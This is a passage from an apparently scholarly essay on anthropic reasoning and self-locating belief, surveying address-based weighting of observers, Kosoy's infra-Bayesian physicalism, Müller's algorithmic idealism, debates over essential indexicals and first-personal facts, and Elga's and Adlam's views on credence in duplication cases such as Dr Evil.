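$$2^{-(L+20)} + 2^{-(L+20)} = 2^{-(L+19)}.$$

Two copies therefore weigh as much as one observer with a 19-bit address, and 1,024 copies as much as one with a 10-bit address. More copies carry more weight, as they do under the rule that counts processors, but counting them doesn't require a separate step.

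The rule also deals with Putnam's rock. You can find your present experience in the jostling of a crystal's atoms if you can choose any translation, but a program that does this must include the translation, which is about as long as a full description of the experience. Finney thought that such a description would take at least gigabytes, whereas a program that finds a brain in a universe like ours might need fewer than 1,000 bits. The crystal therefore adds practically nothing to the experience's weight. Sutter and colleagues saw no principled limit on how complex a translation can be before it stops counting. The rule needs no such limit, because each additional bit of translation halves the weight.

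But some addresses are shorter than others. "The first position" is a much shorter description than a typical 20-bit number. If it takes 8 bits, the observer there has $2^{12}$, or 4,096, times the weight of an observer whose address takes all 20. Prisoners in Bostrom's dungeon would have to give extra credence to being in cell 1, or in any other cell with a short description, and this is hard to justify.

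The type of address also affects how much weight a world gets for having many observers. Bostrom's coin creates two men on heads and one on tails. If an address picks out a man, each man on heads needs one bit and the man on tails needs none. The two men on heads then have the same combined weight as the man on tails, so heads has a probability of 1/2 in the dark, as it does under self-sampling alone. If an address instead picks out one of two rooms, and one room is empty on tails, every man needs one bit. Heads then has twice the weight of tails and a probability of 2/3, as it does if you add self-indication. The universal prior mixes all such schemes and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

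### Bigger brains and the choice of machine

A program can locate a larger object with a shorter address. If a brain fills two neighbouring positions whose addresses differ only in the last bit, the program can leave out that bit and still locate the brain. So a brain with twice the volume needs an address one bit shorter and gets twice the weight. If body A's 6 kg processor and body B's three 1 kg processors are made of the same material, the probability of being in A is 2/3, the same as under the mass rule.

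The reason is different, though. A lead plate bolted to the robot would count under the mass rule, but here it counts only if it makes the mind easier to find.

Time works the same way. A slow brain stays in each state for longer, so the address can specify the time less precisely. A mind that moves to hardware a thousand times smaller and a million times faster would need an address about 30 bits longer, and its weight would fall to around a billionth of what it was. Finney tentatively accepted such results, and said that uploading yourself to a tiny, fast computer might then be like taking a large chance of dying. Belrose's complaint that efficient hardware shouldn't reduce how much a mind counts applies even more strongly here.

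But a program doesn't have to use coordinates. "The heavier of the two brains" and "the lighter of the two brains" are about equally long, which suggests a probability of 1/2 for each brain. A program that searches for individual processors finds one in A and three in B, which suggests 1/4 for A. Which of these programs is shortest depends on what the computer $U$ can express briefly.

Defenders of the universal prior usually reply that the choice of computer matters little. Any universal computer can simulate any other with a translation program, so switching computers changes each probability by at most a constant factor, however long the string. The Alignment Forum's wiki page *UDASSA* makes a similar point about rival rules for anthropic weight: their advantage over the universal prior is bounded by a limit that depends on how complicated the rival is.

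A constant factor matters little when there are millions of bits of evidence, but the case of the two brains depends on only one or two. Suppose that translating between two computers takes only 10 bits in each direction. Each weight can then change by a factor of up to $2^{10}$, and the ratio between two weights by up to $2^{20}$. A probability of 1/2 on one computer could be about one in a million on the other.

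More evidence does not help either. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) explains that different choices of computer lead to different predictions, which converge as data accumulate. But the two brains have exactly the same data, however much they gather, until one of them looks in the mirror, and by then the question is settled for each of them.

*Why Occam's Razor* suggests letting the observer play the role of the machine. An observer attaches meanings to strings, as a computer attaches outputs to programs, so what counts as simple depends on the observer. The heavy brain and the triple brain run the same mind and would presumably be the same machine, so they would at least give the same number. But then we need to know what makes something an observer that attaches meanings, and the regress about who interprets the interpreter starts again.

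Finney's version avoids the regress because it treats the computer as a mathematical object, so what a given program prints doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it. The rule also doesn't depend on what a brain would have done with other inputs, so a recording can have as much weight as a live run. But this version has to assume that observers are strings of bits, and it requires choosing a computer, a choice Finney calls arbitrary.

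He also states the link to experience rather loosely: "You are more likely to be a high measure information object". He admits that this seems to allow you to be a table or the number 3, and he recommends considering only objects similar to us in nature and complexity. This restriction brings back the reference class, which the rule had seemed to make unnecessary.

Finney worried more about quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, the universe keeps splitting into branches, and a program that locates you has to specify your branch as well as your position. He estimated that this would take far more bits than writing out your experience directly. The shortest program for your present moment would then contain no universe, and the theory would imply that the world around you is probably an illusion. He hoped that some structure among the branches would allow shorter addresses,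 but he had only very tentative ideas about what it might be. Dai later gave up the approach in favour of updateless decision theory, according to *UDASSA*, an entry in a personal wiki.

### Asking only whether a computation is running

In 2021, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy published infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory that does not use addresses. Each hypothesis in the theory describes both the state of the physical world and the results of computations. A mathematical procedure then derives from the hypothesis which computations the world is running. Roughly, the world runs a computation if a different result would have required the world to be different. If 7 × 8 had been 54, a working calculator would have shown 54, so a world containing that calculator runs the multiplication. An ordinary rock would have been the same, so a rock alone does not make the world run it.

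The "infra" part concerns uncertainty. When an agent has no basis for a single probability, it uses a set of probability distributions and chooses the action with the best worst case across the set.

The theory doesn't count copies. A computation is either running or not, and running it on a second machine doesn't change that. Before the two brains look in the mirror, they run the same computation. Afterwards two different computations are running, one that has read the heavy brain's number and one that has read the other brain's number. An agent can be certain of all this, and the theory doesn't add a probability that you are one rather than the other.

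An interview in which Kosoy explained the theory led Belrose to stop weighing brains by the information they process. Copies of an agent can't always be counted, so a reasoner should instead ask how probable it is, under a given hypothesis, that the computation corresponding to its experience is running anywhere. Belrose also tentatively advised that a reasoner with no idea which brain it is should act as if it were the one whose future it expects to be worse.

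mako yass objected to both parts. The frequency of your present experience across all possible universes, with simpler universes counting for more, seemed to mako yass a perfectly coherent quantity, if an absurdly small one. This is close to Dai's rule. And planning for the worst case seemed hard to accept, because the worst worlds might be completely bizarre. They might consist of Boltzmann brains, or have "fallen under the rule of fantastical devils".

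Belrose had answers to the second objection. Kosoy's theory excludes worlds in which an agent runs with false memories, or in which its recorded actions don't match what its policy would have chosen. The agent also plans for the worst of the probability distributions in its set, not the worst imaginable world, so devils matter only if one of those distributions makes them likely. Somebody who dislikes planning for the worst can keep the same logic and plan for the best, but loses the guarantees.

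On the first objection, Belrose asked what the complexity of a mind has to do with how much matter it's made of. Addresses connect the two, since a mind made of more matter is easier to locate. But mako yass's quantity depends on the reference computer as much as Dai's does, so its coherence doesn't give it a unique value.

Kosoy's theory seems open to an objection that neither of them raised in this exchange. Bostrom argues that measurements in a very large universe stop being evidence if identical experiences count only once. The theory's restriction on false memories would answer this only if it could exclude more than hallucinations, because a faulty thermometer can mislead someone without giving them false memories.

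"If 7 × 8 had been 54" is also a counterlogical. Kosoy can make sense of it because her agents are uncertain about the results of computations, and their hypotheses describe how the physical world varies with those results. Which computations are running therefore depends on the hypothesis, which brings her theory closer than any other here to jollybard's view that algorithms exist for reasoners with incomplete knowledge. Her theory starts from an agent's program and hypotheses and uses them to determine where in the physical world the program runs, but it doesn't explain what makes a program somebody's own.

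### Müller's reversal

The physicist Markus Müller also uses the universal prior, but he starts with the observer's state and derives the world from it, rather than using the prior to find an observer in a world.

Müller (2024), in *Algorithmic idealism*, uses the example of a dying patient to introduce the problem. The patient has paid a company to scan their brain and run it in a simulated world, and asks whether they will really wake up there. The doctor replies that this is a non-question, because there is a human being now, there will be a computer later, and those are all the facts. No outside test could prove the doctor wrong, since the simulated person will report having woken up whether the patient survived or a new mind has the patient's memories.

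Müller finds the doctor's view absurd. If you go through with the scan, something will happen to you, and he thinks that there must be something to say about what you should expect. He therefore makes "what will I experience next?" the basic question and answers it with two postulates:

1. At any moment you are a *self state*, an abstract pattern that includes your memories and current observations. Everything there is to say about your past or future depends on this pattern alone.
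2. You then become another self state, at random, and the chances are the ones that a universal method of learning from experience would predict.

In his simplest version, a self state is a string of bits $x$ that grows by one bit at a time. The chance that the next bit is $b$ is

$$\mathbf{M}(b \mid x) = \frac{\mathbf{M}(xb)}{\mathbf{M}(x)},$$

where $\mathbf{M}(x)$ is the chance that a universal computer running a random program prints a string that begins with $x$. After a thousand 1s in a row, the chance that the next bit is 0 is very roughly one in a thousand. Solomonoff invented this formula as a way of forming beliefs. For Müller it is the law of nature, and what we call the laws of physics are an approximation to it.

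He has to show that this theory agrees with physics, because it sounds like one that any experiment could refute. He imagines recording the Earth as an enormous string of data and giving it to brilliant scientists with unlimited computing power. They could use the Earth's fossils, telescope images and physics textbooks to work out the laws of nature and much of the surrounding universe, and then predict what will happen to the Earth next. A universal method of prediction could do the same. If the laws of physics are computable, the method's predictions provably match those of the laws in the long run, with probability 1.

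Müller also tries to explain why there seems to be an external world. In a second theorem, he shows that for any computable process $\mu$ whose shortest program has $K(\mu)$ bits, there is a probability of at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ that your experiences will in the long run follow $\mu$ as closely as you like. This is because drawing bits from $\mathbf{M}$ is like picking a program at random and running it, so you have some chance of picking the one for $\mu$. Once your experiences follow a simple program, you can treat the rest of what it computes as the world you live in. Simpler worlds have a higher minimum probability, and Müller takes this to explain why our world has simple laws. But the minimum for a world that takes 300 bits to specify is only $2^{-300}$, so the theorem doesn't show that a world like ours was likely.

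On this theory, the heavy brain and the triple brain realise one self state, and you are that state, not one brain or the other. The number you'll read next still has a probability, but it doesn't come from counting brains. Müller holds, for example, that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are, because a good method of prediction wouldn't lead you to expect chaos. Finney starts from almost the same formula but disagrees with Müller about copying, because he gives exact copies more weight.

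*On the significance of Wigner's Friend in contexts beyond quantum foundations* (2024) shows what the formula implies when someone wakes up as one of several copies. If the possible futures have equally long descriptions and none of them is related to the person's past, they get approximately equal probabilities, which suggests 1/2 for each model number. But Müller avoids choosing a universal computer by counting a result as a prediction only if it is the same for every computer. Such results concern the long run. For a single glance in a mirror, some computers give one number the higher probability and some the other. So the theory seems to give no definite answer to this question, though it was meant to make it answerable.

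It also has consequences that many people will find worse than having no answer. Because each self state develops according to its own chances, two people don't in general share a world, and objective reality is only a statistical approximation. The simplest version also can't represent forgetting, because a string that only grows keeps its entire past. Müller is working on better versions, and *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) describes the theory as an active research program, not a settled solution.

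The regress can't start here, because a self state's chances don't depend on anything interpreting it. Most self states aren't observers, and the law still applies to them. But Müller gets this result by assuming that you are always in some self state, without saying which. He allows that a self state might encode a human brain, a hard disc, the whole Earth or the left half of some mammal's brain, and in each case the theory predicts what will happen to you *if* you are that pattern. Your whole brain and its left half encode different patterns, and the theory applies to both without determining which one you are.

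## Whether the first-person standpoint is given or derived

Müller assumes that you are always some self state, so he starts from a first-person standpoint and doesn't try to explain it. There is an older dispute about whether anyone could explain it, which usually begins with examples of people who have all the relevant information but don't know that it is about them.

Perry (1979), in *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, then realising that he was that shopper. He had correctly believed from the start that the shopper was making a mess, so he asks which new belief made him stop and look in his own cart. The obvious candidate is "I am making a mess", and nothing seems able to replace the "I". "John Perry is making a mess" would explain why he stopped only if he also believed that he was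 John Perry. If he had thought he was Charles de Gaulle, "de Gaulle is making a mess" would have explained it just as well. Pointing to the man doesn't help either. Suppose Perry sees a man with a leaking sack in a mirror, fails to recognise himself, and says, truly, "He is making a mess." He now has a true belief about the right man, but he walks faster to catch up with him instead of checking his own cart.

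Words like "I", "here" and "now" are indexicals, whose reference depends on who uses them, where and when. Perry calls an indexical essential when replacing it with another word would spoil the explanation of someone's action. A professor may know all morning that his meeting starts at noon, yet stay at his desk at noon until he realises that it starts *now*.

The shopper could have learned more about the supermarket, but the two gods on their mountains have nothing more to learn about their world. Lewis (1979), in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se*, argues that a god could know which possible world is real and still not know which mountain he lives on. Suppose there is a second possible world exactly like theirs except that the gods have changed places, and each god is unsure which world is real. If you told a god, he could forget about the other world, but the real one would still contain two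 mountains, and for all he knows he could be living on either.

### Two ways of being basic

The claim that the first-person standpoint is basic could mean two things. A standpoint is basic in the order of reasoning if everyone has to start from one and can't reach it from premises that leave it out. It is basic in the world if some fact about who has it is a metaphysical primitive. A standpoint can be basic in the first sense without being basic in the second. Astronomers, for example, had to start from what they could see from Earth, even though the planets don't go round the Earth.

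dadadarren, who objected to de Scorraille's account of choice, defends the claim about reasoning in *Anthropics and Embedded Agency*, under the name perspective-based reasoning. On the usual view, you begin with an objective picture of the world and then add the information that you are here and that it is now. dadadarren reverses this order by treating your own perspective as an axiom. You also mustn't switch perspectives halfway through an argument, just as you can't prove a theorem by taking some axioms from ordinary geometry and others from a geometry without parallel lines.

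The rule against switching views excludes the question "Which of the two brains is me?" From outside, there are two brains and neither is "me", while from inside there is only this one. The question mixes the two views, as Emmy's did, so dadadarren assigns no probability to either answer. Like Alexei, a reasoner who follows this rule never has to redraw the boundary between himself and everything else.

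This boundary isn't always given. Somebody designed Alexei's controller, but nobody has told the triple brain whether "this brain" means one processor or all three. People also often succeed in combining an outside description with what they can see from where they are. Lewis explains how Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, could find out who he is. Lingens sees what is in front of him, and he may eventually read that exactly one person in the world, Rudolf Lingens in aisle five, is in that situation.

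dadadarren could allow this on the ground that Lingens reads the book from his own perspective throughout. But the two brains can read their floor plan in the same way. Their difficulty is that the plan shows two brains with the same view, which looks more like a shortage of information than a confusion of perspectives.

### First-personal facts

List (2023), in *The first-personal argument against physicalism*, makes a claim about the world. His target is the view that the physical facts fix all the others, as the positions of the dots in a printed picture fix whether it shows a triangle. The argument has three premises:

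1. Some facts about experience are first-personal, such as the fact that *I* am seeing a red tomato.
2. Physical facts are third-personal, so they are the same whoever states them.
3. Third-personal facts don't fix first-personal ones.

If all three are true, the physical facts don't fix everything, and physicalism is false.

The two gods support the third premise. The third-personal facts are the same for both, but "I am the one who throws manna" is true for only one of them. For the second premise, List points to the history of science, which has moved further and further from any particular observer's viewpoint. He grants exceptions such as Carlo Rovelli's relational interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which some facts about a system hold only relative to an observer, which can be any physical system. But such theories are outside the mainstream of physics.

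The first premise is the most disputed. If Christian List says "I am seeing a tomato" and somebody else says "Christian is seeing a tomato", they seem to report the same fact in different words. List answers that treating them as the same fact leaves out something about the world as he finds it. He cites the philosopher Giovanni Merlo, who says that if he wrote a book about the world as he found it, Giovanni would be the main character, and the book would be incomplete if it didn't mention this.

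Adding souls or non-physical properties wouldn't complete the book. A dualist's inventory of the world is longer than a physicalist's, but it still lists who has which properties without marking anyone as "me". The philosopher Benj Hellie asks why, of all the subjects there are, this is the one whose pains he feels. Christian List allows that the question may have no answer, but he thinks a theory must at least include the brute fact "I am Christian". By that standard, Cutter's proposed law linking a brain to an immaterial subject isn't enough. List's brute fact is the sort of primitive that jollybard denies, and List argues for it without mentioning algorithms.

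This fact is odd, though, because it holds from List's perspective and a different one holds from yours. If both are facts, it's hard to see how they can belong to a single world. List names several theories that might accommodate them, including his own "many-worlds theory of consciousness", and says it is far from clear which, if any, is defensible. Perry considered this option in 1979 and had no decisive argument against a universe with countless private perspectives in addition to the world we share. But he believed only in the shared world, and he didn't think his shopper example gave him a reason to change his mind.

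The two gods may also be the wrong example for an argument about experience, because nothing in their story requires them to feel anything. If Burock's robot A had a floor plan showing both robots but no "You are here" mark, it would lack the same kind of information, and few people would conclude that physics leaves out a fact about robots. List could reply that a robot without experiences has no first-personal facts. But then his argument would depend on what is special about experience, and he would be back in the debate about whether physical facts fix experience, which he thinks has stalled and was trying to get past.

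### Whose view is on the screen

Conitzer (2018), in *A Puzzle about Further Facts*, asks when a person can infer that there are facts beyond the physical ones. A further fact, in his sense, is one that the laws and starting conditions of a world leave open. He compares three cases:

- **Case A.** Fonda wanders into a computer lab and watches a simulated world on a monitor, from the viewpoint of an agent called Alpha. She works out the simulation's laws of physics. She then realises that there must also be code that determines whose view appears on the screen and in what colours. A programmer could switch to another agent's view without changing anything in the simulated world.
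- **Case B.** Fonda puts on a virtual reality headset that shows Alpha's view, and becomes so absorbed that she forgets everything outside the simulation, including who she is. She wonders why *this* perspective is the one that appears, and concludes that there must be further facts.
- **Case C.** Fonda walks outside, looks at the ordinary world and reasons in the same way.

Fonda's reasoning is clearly good in Case A, so anyone who thinks it is bad in Case C has to say where it stops working. Conitzer doubts that this happens between B and C, because Fonda's evidence is meant to be the same in both, and he can adjust Case B to remove any difference somebody points out. For example, if it matters that she can't act in the simulation, he can let her control Alpha. So he thinks the reasoning most plausibly stops working between A and B. Fonda knows in Case A that she isn't Alpha, but in Case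 B she *is* Alpha for all she knows, and it's unclear how any other perspective could have appeared to Alpha.

But her conclusion in Case B is true, since somebody in the lab could switch her headset to another agent's view. If our evidence is no better than hers, we can't be certain that our own world has no further facts. A physicalist can say at most that we have no good reason to believe in them.

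Conitzer also notices that the choice of viewpoint is harder to explain away than the colours. Fonda might suppose that the simulated laws somehow make the sky look as it does. It's much less plausible that they make Alpha's view the one that appears, because Alpha is one of many similar agents and the laws apply to all of them in the same way. Only the possibility that Fonda is Alpha blocks the inference.

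This doesn't give List the fact he wants. Fonda's further facts go beyond the simulated physics, but to the people in the lab they are ordinary facts about code and who is wearing which headset. If two visitors were lost in indistinguishable simulations, Fonda could have a complete description of the lab, including both visitors, and still not know which one she was. We can use an outer world to explain how Alpha's view reaches a particular person, much as AIXI's designer can explain where AIXI's percepts come from. But Fonda can then ask "which one am I?" about the outer world.

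### A word for whoever uses it

According to the deflationary reply, no fact was ever missing, because "I" just refers to whoever uses it, a rule Perry (1997) explains in *Indexicals and Demonstratives*. If each of the two brains answers "Which one am I?" with "this one", both are right.

The rule also explains how two people can think alike when only one of them is right. Lewis uses Perry's example of Heimson, a madman who believes he is the philosopher David Hume. Heimson's head may match Hume's in every way that matters to what he believes, so both believe "I am Hume", but only Hume is right. Lewis concludes that each ascribes to himself the property of being Hume, which only Hume has. He argues that their belief can't be a claim about their world, because such a claim would be true for both or false for both. Likewise, if both brains guess "I am the heavy one", one guess is correct, and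 an outsider can find out which by weighing them. The outside description therefore contains everything that makes the guess correct.

Still, neither brain can learn from the description which one it is. Lewis thinks this makes the description incomplete but not misleading. A map that leaves out the railways misrepresents the countryside, but a portable map isn't faulty because it lacks a dot marking its own location.

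Perry avoids private facts in a similar way, by separating what people believe from the state of mind in which they believe it. Shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess" share a state of mind, which leads them to check their carts, but each believes something about a different person. Anyone can believe of John Perry that he is making a mess, but only he can believe it by being in that state.

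Some philosophers think that even this makes too much of indexicals. In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever set out to show that "the entire topic is an illusion". *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical* quotes that line and sides with Perry against them. One sceptical argument compares the shopper with Lois Lane, who knows that Superman can fly but not that Clark Kent can. She has two names for one man, and nobody thinks that a special kind of fact is needed to explain her ignorance.

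Torre and Weber, in *De Se Puzzles and Frege Puzzles*, argue that the two kinds of puzzle differ. Objective information is enough to solve Lois's problem, since she only has to be told that Clark is Superman, but it isn't enough to solve the gods' problem. Also, anybody can think of Clark as "Superman", but nobody else can think of you in the way you do when you think "I". Perry (2022), in *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, also maintains that there are essential indexicals, at least in his original sense. But all three could be right about how to explain thought and action even if there are no first-personal facts of List's kind.

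Robert Stalnaker questions Lewis's description of the gods. On his view, if you don't know where you are in the world, you don't know which possible world is actual. The mark in a centred world identifies whose belief it is, but what the person believes is still a claim about the world. So when the heavy brain wonders which brain it is, it is wondering whether *this very thought* is occurring in the heavier hardware. Stalnaker can answer Lewis that nobody could tell a god which world is actual without also telling him which god he is. The drawback is that this answer requires two possible worlds that differ only in which god, or which thought, is in which place. A description in general terms, such as "one brain is heavier and both are wondering which they are", fits both worlds.

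Whichever version is right, "this one" is a safe answer because it tells you so little. Perry's *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023) describes a soldier who performs heroic deeds in battle and then loses his memory through an injury. If he later reads about the hero, he may be sure that he is "this man" without knowing that he is the man in the story. The two brains are in much the same position before they look in the mirror.

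### Starting from here

Jessica Taylor thinks that indexicals can't just be shorthand for objective descriptions. "The dog at these coordinates" might not single out "the dog over there", because a very large universe could contain a duplicate Earth with a dog at the same coordinates. People pat dogs without first working out a description that rules out such duplicates, so our ability to refer to a dog can't depend on having one. Similarly, a computer can reach itself through the address 127.0.0.1, which means "this machine" on every machine and works without an internet connection.

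Taylor applies the same idea to physics. Before chemistry, people used "water" for the stuff in their rivers and cups without knowing what it was made of. "The physical world" likewise refers to whatever produces the experimental results that reach us. Most anthropic reasoning starts from a physical description and looks for observers in it, whereas Taylor starts from where she is and looks for physics. She compares this to being lost in an amusement park, where you can say either that you don't know where you are or that you are right here and don't know where the entrance is. Starting from your own position makes one observer easy to find, though she admits that it makes the others harder to find.

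A reader objected by imagining creatures that evolve in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. Someone watching the grid could give a mechanical explanation of everything the creatures say, including any theory they have that standpoints are fundamental. Taylor replied that the watcher has direct access only to the cells. To recognize that creatures in the grid refer to things, the watcher needs a concept of referring, which comes from the watcher's own life.

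She also said that a neutral map of both worlds wouldn't treat anybody as special, and she doesn't claim that physicalism is false. So she mainly defends the claim that standpoints come first in reasoning. Her arguments support only this claim, because they concern how we refer to things. A climber can point at Mount Everest only from a particular place, but the mountain doesn't depend on where the climber is standing.

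In *How Do We Observe Relational Observables?* (2024), the philosopher of physics Emily Adlam tries to derive part of the first-person standpoint. The paper starts from the standard interpretation of general relativity, on which a statement such as "the field has this strength at that point" doesn't describe anything real by itself. Roughly, only relations are real, such as "the pendulum has this speed when the clock reads noon". These relations are timeless, meaning that they never start or stop holding. Suppose your experience depends on relations between your brain's states and a clock inside your brain. Nothing seems to stop you from being aware of all these relations together, so it's puzzling that you always find yourself at one particular time.

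Adlam's answer is that people make decisions as well as being aware of things. If you know on Monday that on Tuesday you will eat a cake you baked on Monday, you can't still be deciding whether to bake it. And if you could make both days' decisions together, you might decide to eat the cake but not to bake it, which is impossible. An agent therefore can't fully know its later actions while it is deliberating, so deliberating places it at a particular time in a way that awareness alone doesn't. She suggests that consciousness may depend on relations in the brain that connect memories and sensations to decisions.

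She says she isn't treating consciousness as fundamental or nonphysical. On her account, having a standpoint in time follows from being a certain kind of physical agent. Like jollybard, she gives an important role to a reasoner with incomplete knowledge, but the relations in her account hold regardless of what anyone knows. The account explains why an agent experiences itself as being at some time, but not why you are at this time or why you are this agent. Monday's deliberation has its own "now" and so does Tuesday's, and if the two brains deliberate at the same moment, each has its own "I".

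### What the six-step argument denies

jollybard's argument is about what is basic in the world. It doesn't deny that everyone has to start reasoning from a standpoint, and it even relies on something similar, since only a reasoner inside the world can use counterfactuals as jollybard describes. dadadarren could therefore accept step 5, that anthropic binding is not a metaphysical primitive, and so could Taylor. Perry, Lewis and Adlam don't need such a primitive either, and Conitzer asks only whether we are entitled to infer further facts, not whether there are any. Of these writers, only List contradicts step 5 directly.

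If List is right, the argument must go wrong before step 5, most likely at step 1, because "I am Christian" would be a brute fact whether or not observers are algorithms. But this fact wouldn't supply the theory of anthropic weight that mako yass wanted. A different fact holds from each brain's standpoint, and neither implies that a brain should assign a probability of 1/2 or 2/3 before it knows which fact holds for it.

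If the deflationary account is right, step 5 is true but step 6 doesn't follow. What "I" refers to depends on which physical system is having the thought, so the link isn't primitive, and each brain's answer is still correct or incorrect. The account works well for two prisoners or two gods, but it works for the triple brain only if there is a fact about how many systems are having the thought.

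## What credence to hold and what bet to take

If a brain's guess "I am the heavy one" is either right or wrong, it makes sense to ask how confident the brain should be before it looks in the mirror. Philosophers mostly study this question with cases where nobody disputes how many observers there are, so the only doubt is which one you are.

### Dr Evil and his duplicate

Adam Elga's *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004) contains the best-known case. Dr Evil is about to destroy the Earth from a battlestation on the moon when he receives a message from the Earth's defenders. They have made a duplicate of him and put it in a replica of the battlestation, where its experiences match his at every moment, including reading this message. They will treat the duplicate well if it surrenders and torture it if it doesn't. Nobody can reach Dr Evil on the moon, so he has nothing to fear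 if he is sure he is there.

Elga thinks Dr Evil should be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is Dr Evil. His general rule is that "similar centered worlds deserve equal credence", where two centred worlds are similar if they belong to the same possible world and feel the same from the inside. With 99 duplicates, Dr Evil should be 99% confident that he is one of them. The rule doesn't require you to take every sceptical story so seriously. It doesn't apply when you wonder whether your whole life has been a dream, because you are then comparing two different possible worlds.

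Elga supports the rule with a story about a man called Al:

1. While Al is asleep, somebody makes a duplicate of him and tosses a coin that has a 10% chance of landing heads. Both men then wake up. Let $a$ be the credence each should give to being Al, and $d$ the credence he should give to being the duplicate. The coin has nothing to do with which man he is.
2. Now change the story so that only one man wakes, Al on heads or the duplicate on tails, and he knows this. Elga thinks that his credence in heads should be 10%.
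3. In the first story, each man should therefore also give heads 10% on the supposition that either it landed heads and he is Al, or it landed tails and he is the duplicate.

This means that

$$\frac{0.1a}{0.1a + 0.9d} = 0.1,$$

which is true only if $a = d$.

*A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021) accepts that equal credence is a reasonable policy when you see no reason for unequal credences, but argues that a calculation like this can't establish it because the reasoning is circular. Suppose a man in the first story is 80% confident that he is Al. The supposition in step 3 is four times as likely on heads as on tails, so it should raise his credence in heads from 10% to $0.08/0.26$, or about 31%. His credence would stay at 10% only if he already gave equal credence to being either man.

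Weatherson, in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, complains more generally that principles like Elga's usually confuse risk with uncertainty. If you know that an urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, drawing red is a risk with known odds. If you have no idea what is in the urn, you still have no reason to favour red over black, but that doesn't mean you should be as sure of 50% as you were with the first urn. Dr Evil's ignorance may be of the second kind.

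### Uncertainty without a process

Adlam, in *Questioning Self-Location*, imagines that scientists put you to sleep, make seven duplicates of you and destroy your original body. They dye the duplicates' hair in the seven colours of the rainbow. When you wake up, you don't know your hair colour until you find a mirror. Adlam (2024), in *Against Self-Location*, argues that reason doesn't require any particular credence that your hair is blue, not even the obvious 1/7.

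Adlam distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about where you are. Suppose you wake without an alarm and wonder whether it is six or seven o'clock. In each possible world you woke at just one time this morning, so you are unsure which world is real. Adlam calls this superficially self-locating uncertainty, because someone else could ask the same question without using "I", by asking how long you slept, and could answer it by studying human sleep. In the rainbow case, all seven positions belong to one possible world, so you can know everything about that world and still not know which duplicate you are. This is pure self-locating uncertainty.

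In the superficial case, a biological process determined when you woke, and your credences should reflect what you know about it. In the rainbow case, the scientists made seven people, and no further process assigned *you* to one of them. An onlooker can't help you either. He can say that the duplicate on the far left has blue hair, but once he has described all seven, he has no remaining uncertainty that matches yours.

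Small details can turn uncertainty about which observer you are into ordinary uncertainty about the world. If exactly one of two dyes stings, a duplicate with sore eyes can ask whether the stinging dye is the blue one. That is an ordinary question about dyes, so reason may now constrain the answer. But it would be surprising if a slight sting determined whether a credence can be irrational.

Adlam rejects the third step of Elga's argument. When only one man wakes, his uncertainty is superficial, because the coin determined who it would be, so 10% is the right credence in heads. When both wake, their uncertainty is partly pure, and nothing fixes the ratio in the formula. Adlam concludes that if the men learn that the supposition is true, the formula no longer tells them what to believe. This reply relies on her view that pure credences are unconstrained, so it shows that her position is consistent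 but not that Elga's is wrong.

*No, you don't need self-locating evidence* argues instead that ordinary probability already covers these cases. If you are in Paris in half of the runs of an experiment and in California in the other half, each has a probability of 1/2, whether or not a clone of you is in the other place. This works if something sends you to one city or the other. But if every run puts one copy in each city, the argument has to assume that *you* are in Paris in half of the runs, which Adlam disputes.

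### Credence as caring

Bostrom defended the prisoners' 90% credence by pointing out that most of them would win if they all bet accordingly. Adlam replies that this maximises the prisoners' combined winnings, while most gamblers care only about their own. A selfish gambler can't help herself in particular, because her copies think exactly as she does and will all make the same bet, but she can still choose which copies to favour instead of maximising their combined winnings.

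Adlam adapts an example by the philosopher David Albert. Five copies of a woman spend a year in comas. They get the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and copies with higher numbers get more food. On waking, before she can tell how heavy she is, each copy bets on her number. If the woman wants as many copies as possible to win, they should all bet on 1, which wins for two of the five. If she instead cares about her copies in proportion to their mass, they should all bet on 10, provided the copy with that number weighs more than the two with the 1s combined and more than any other copy. They will then bet like people who believe that a copy's anthropic weight is proportional to her mass, even if they have no opinion about anthropic weight.

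In general, let $c_i$ be how much you care about what copy $i$ wins. The best bets are the ones you would make if your credence in being copy $i$ were

$$p_i = \frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}.$$

This is the formula for anthropic weight with concern in place of mass or number. The credences follow from the goal, so no experiment could show that you had the right goal and the wrong credences. When you bet on a coin, by contrast, you can want as much money as possible and still need to find out whether the coin is biased. Adlam, who borrows the term "caring measure" from the philosopher Hilary Greaves's work on quantum mechanics, concludes that practical reason can't fix pure credences, because it doesn't tell you whom to care about.

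A selfish gambler who gives herself a weight of 1 and everybody else 0 still can't work out which credence to hold. The best credence under those weights is complete certainty about where she actually is, and she can't adopt that without knowing where she is. Repeating the experiment doesn't help, because if we could follow one person through many rounds, we could describe her as the woman who won the third round, and her uncertainty would be superficial.

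In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Elga responded to the view that no credence is required by describing a teleporter that destroys your body and creates one copy of you on a ship called the *Enterprise* and a hundred on ships called the *Potemkin*. All the copies wake in identical rooms. The door leads to a pizza party on the *Enterprise* and to an airlock on each *Potemkin*. Elga finds it hard to give up the idea that the question of whether it is reasonable to open the door has an answer.

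Adlam's view does give most people an answer. If you don't care more about the copy on the *Enterprise* than about the others, you shouldn't send a hundred people into space so that one can eat pizza. The answer changes only for someone who cares about that copy alone. But concern for a group of 101 people seems to be the wrong explanation for leaving the door closed. Most travellers would leave it closed because they were afraid of dying themselves, and wouldn't need to consider how they felt about the others.

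Elga said in the same interview that he is "a lot less confident" in equal credence than he used to be, largely because of Boltzmann brains. These may outnumber ordinary observers with experiences like yours if the universe lasts long enough, and his rule then implies that you are probably one of them. Adlam can avoid this conclusion, because a Boltzmann brain vanishes before it can enjoy its winnings, so you may reasonably ignore it when you bet. But you may still worry that you are one, even if you have good reason not to bet on it.

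### Equal shares of what?

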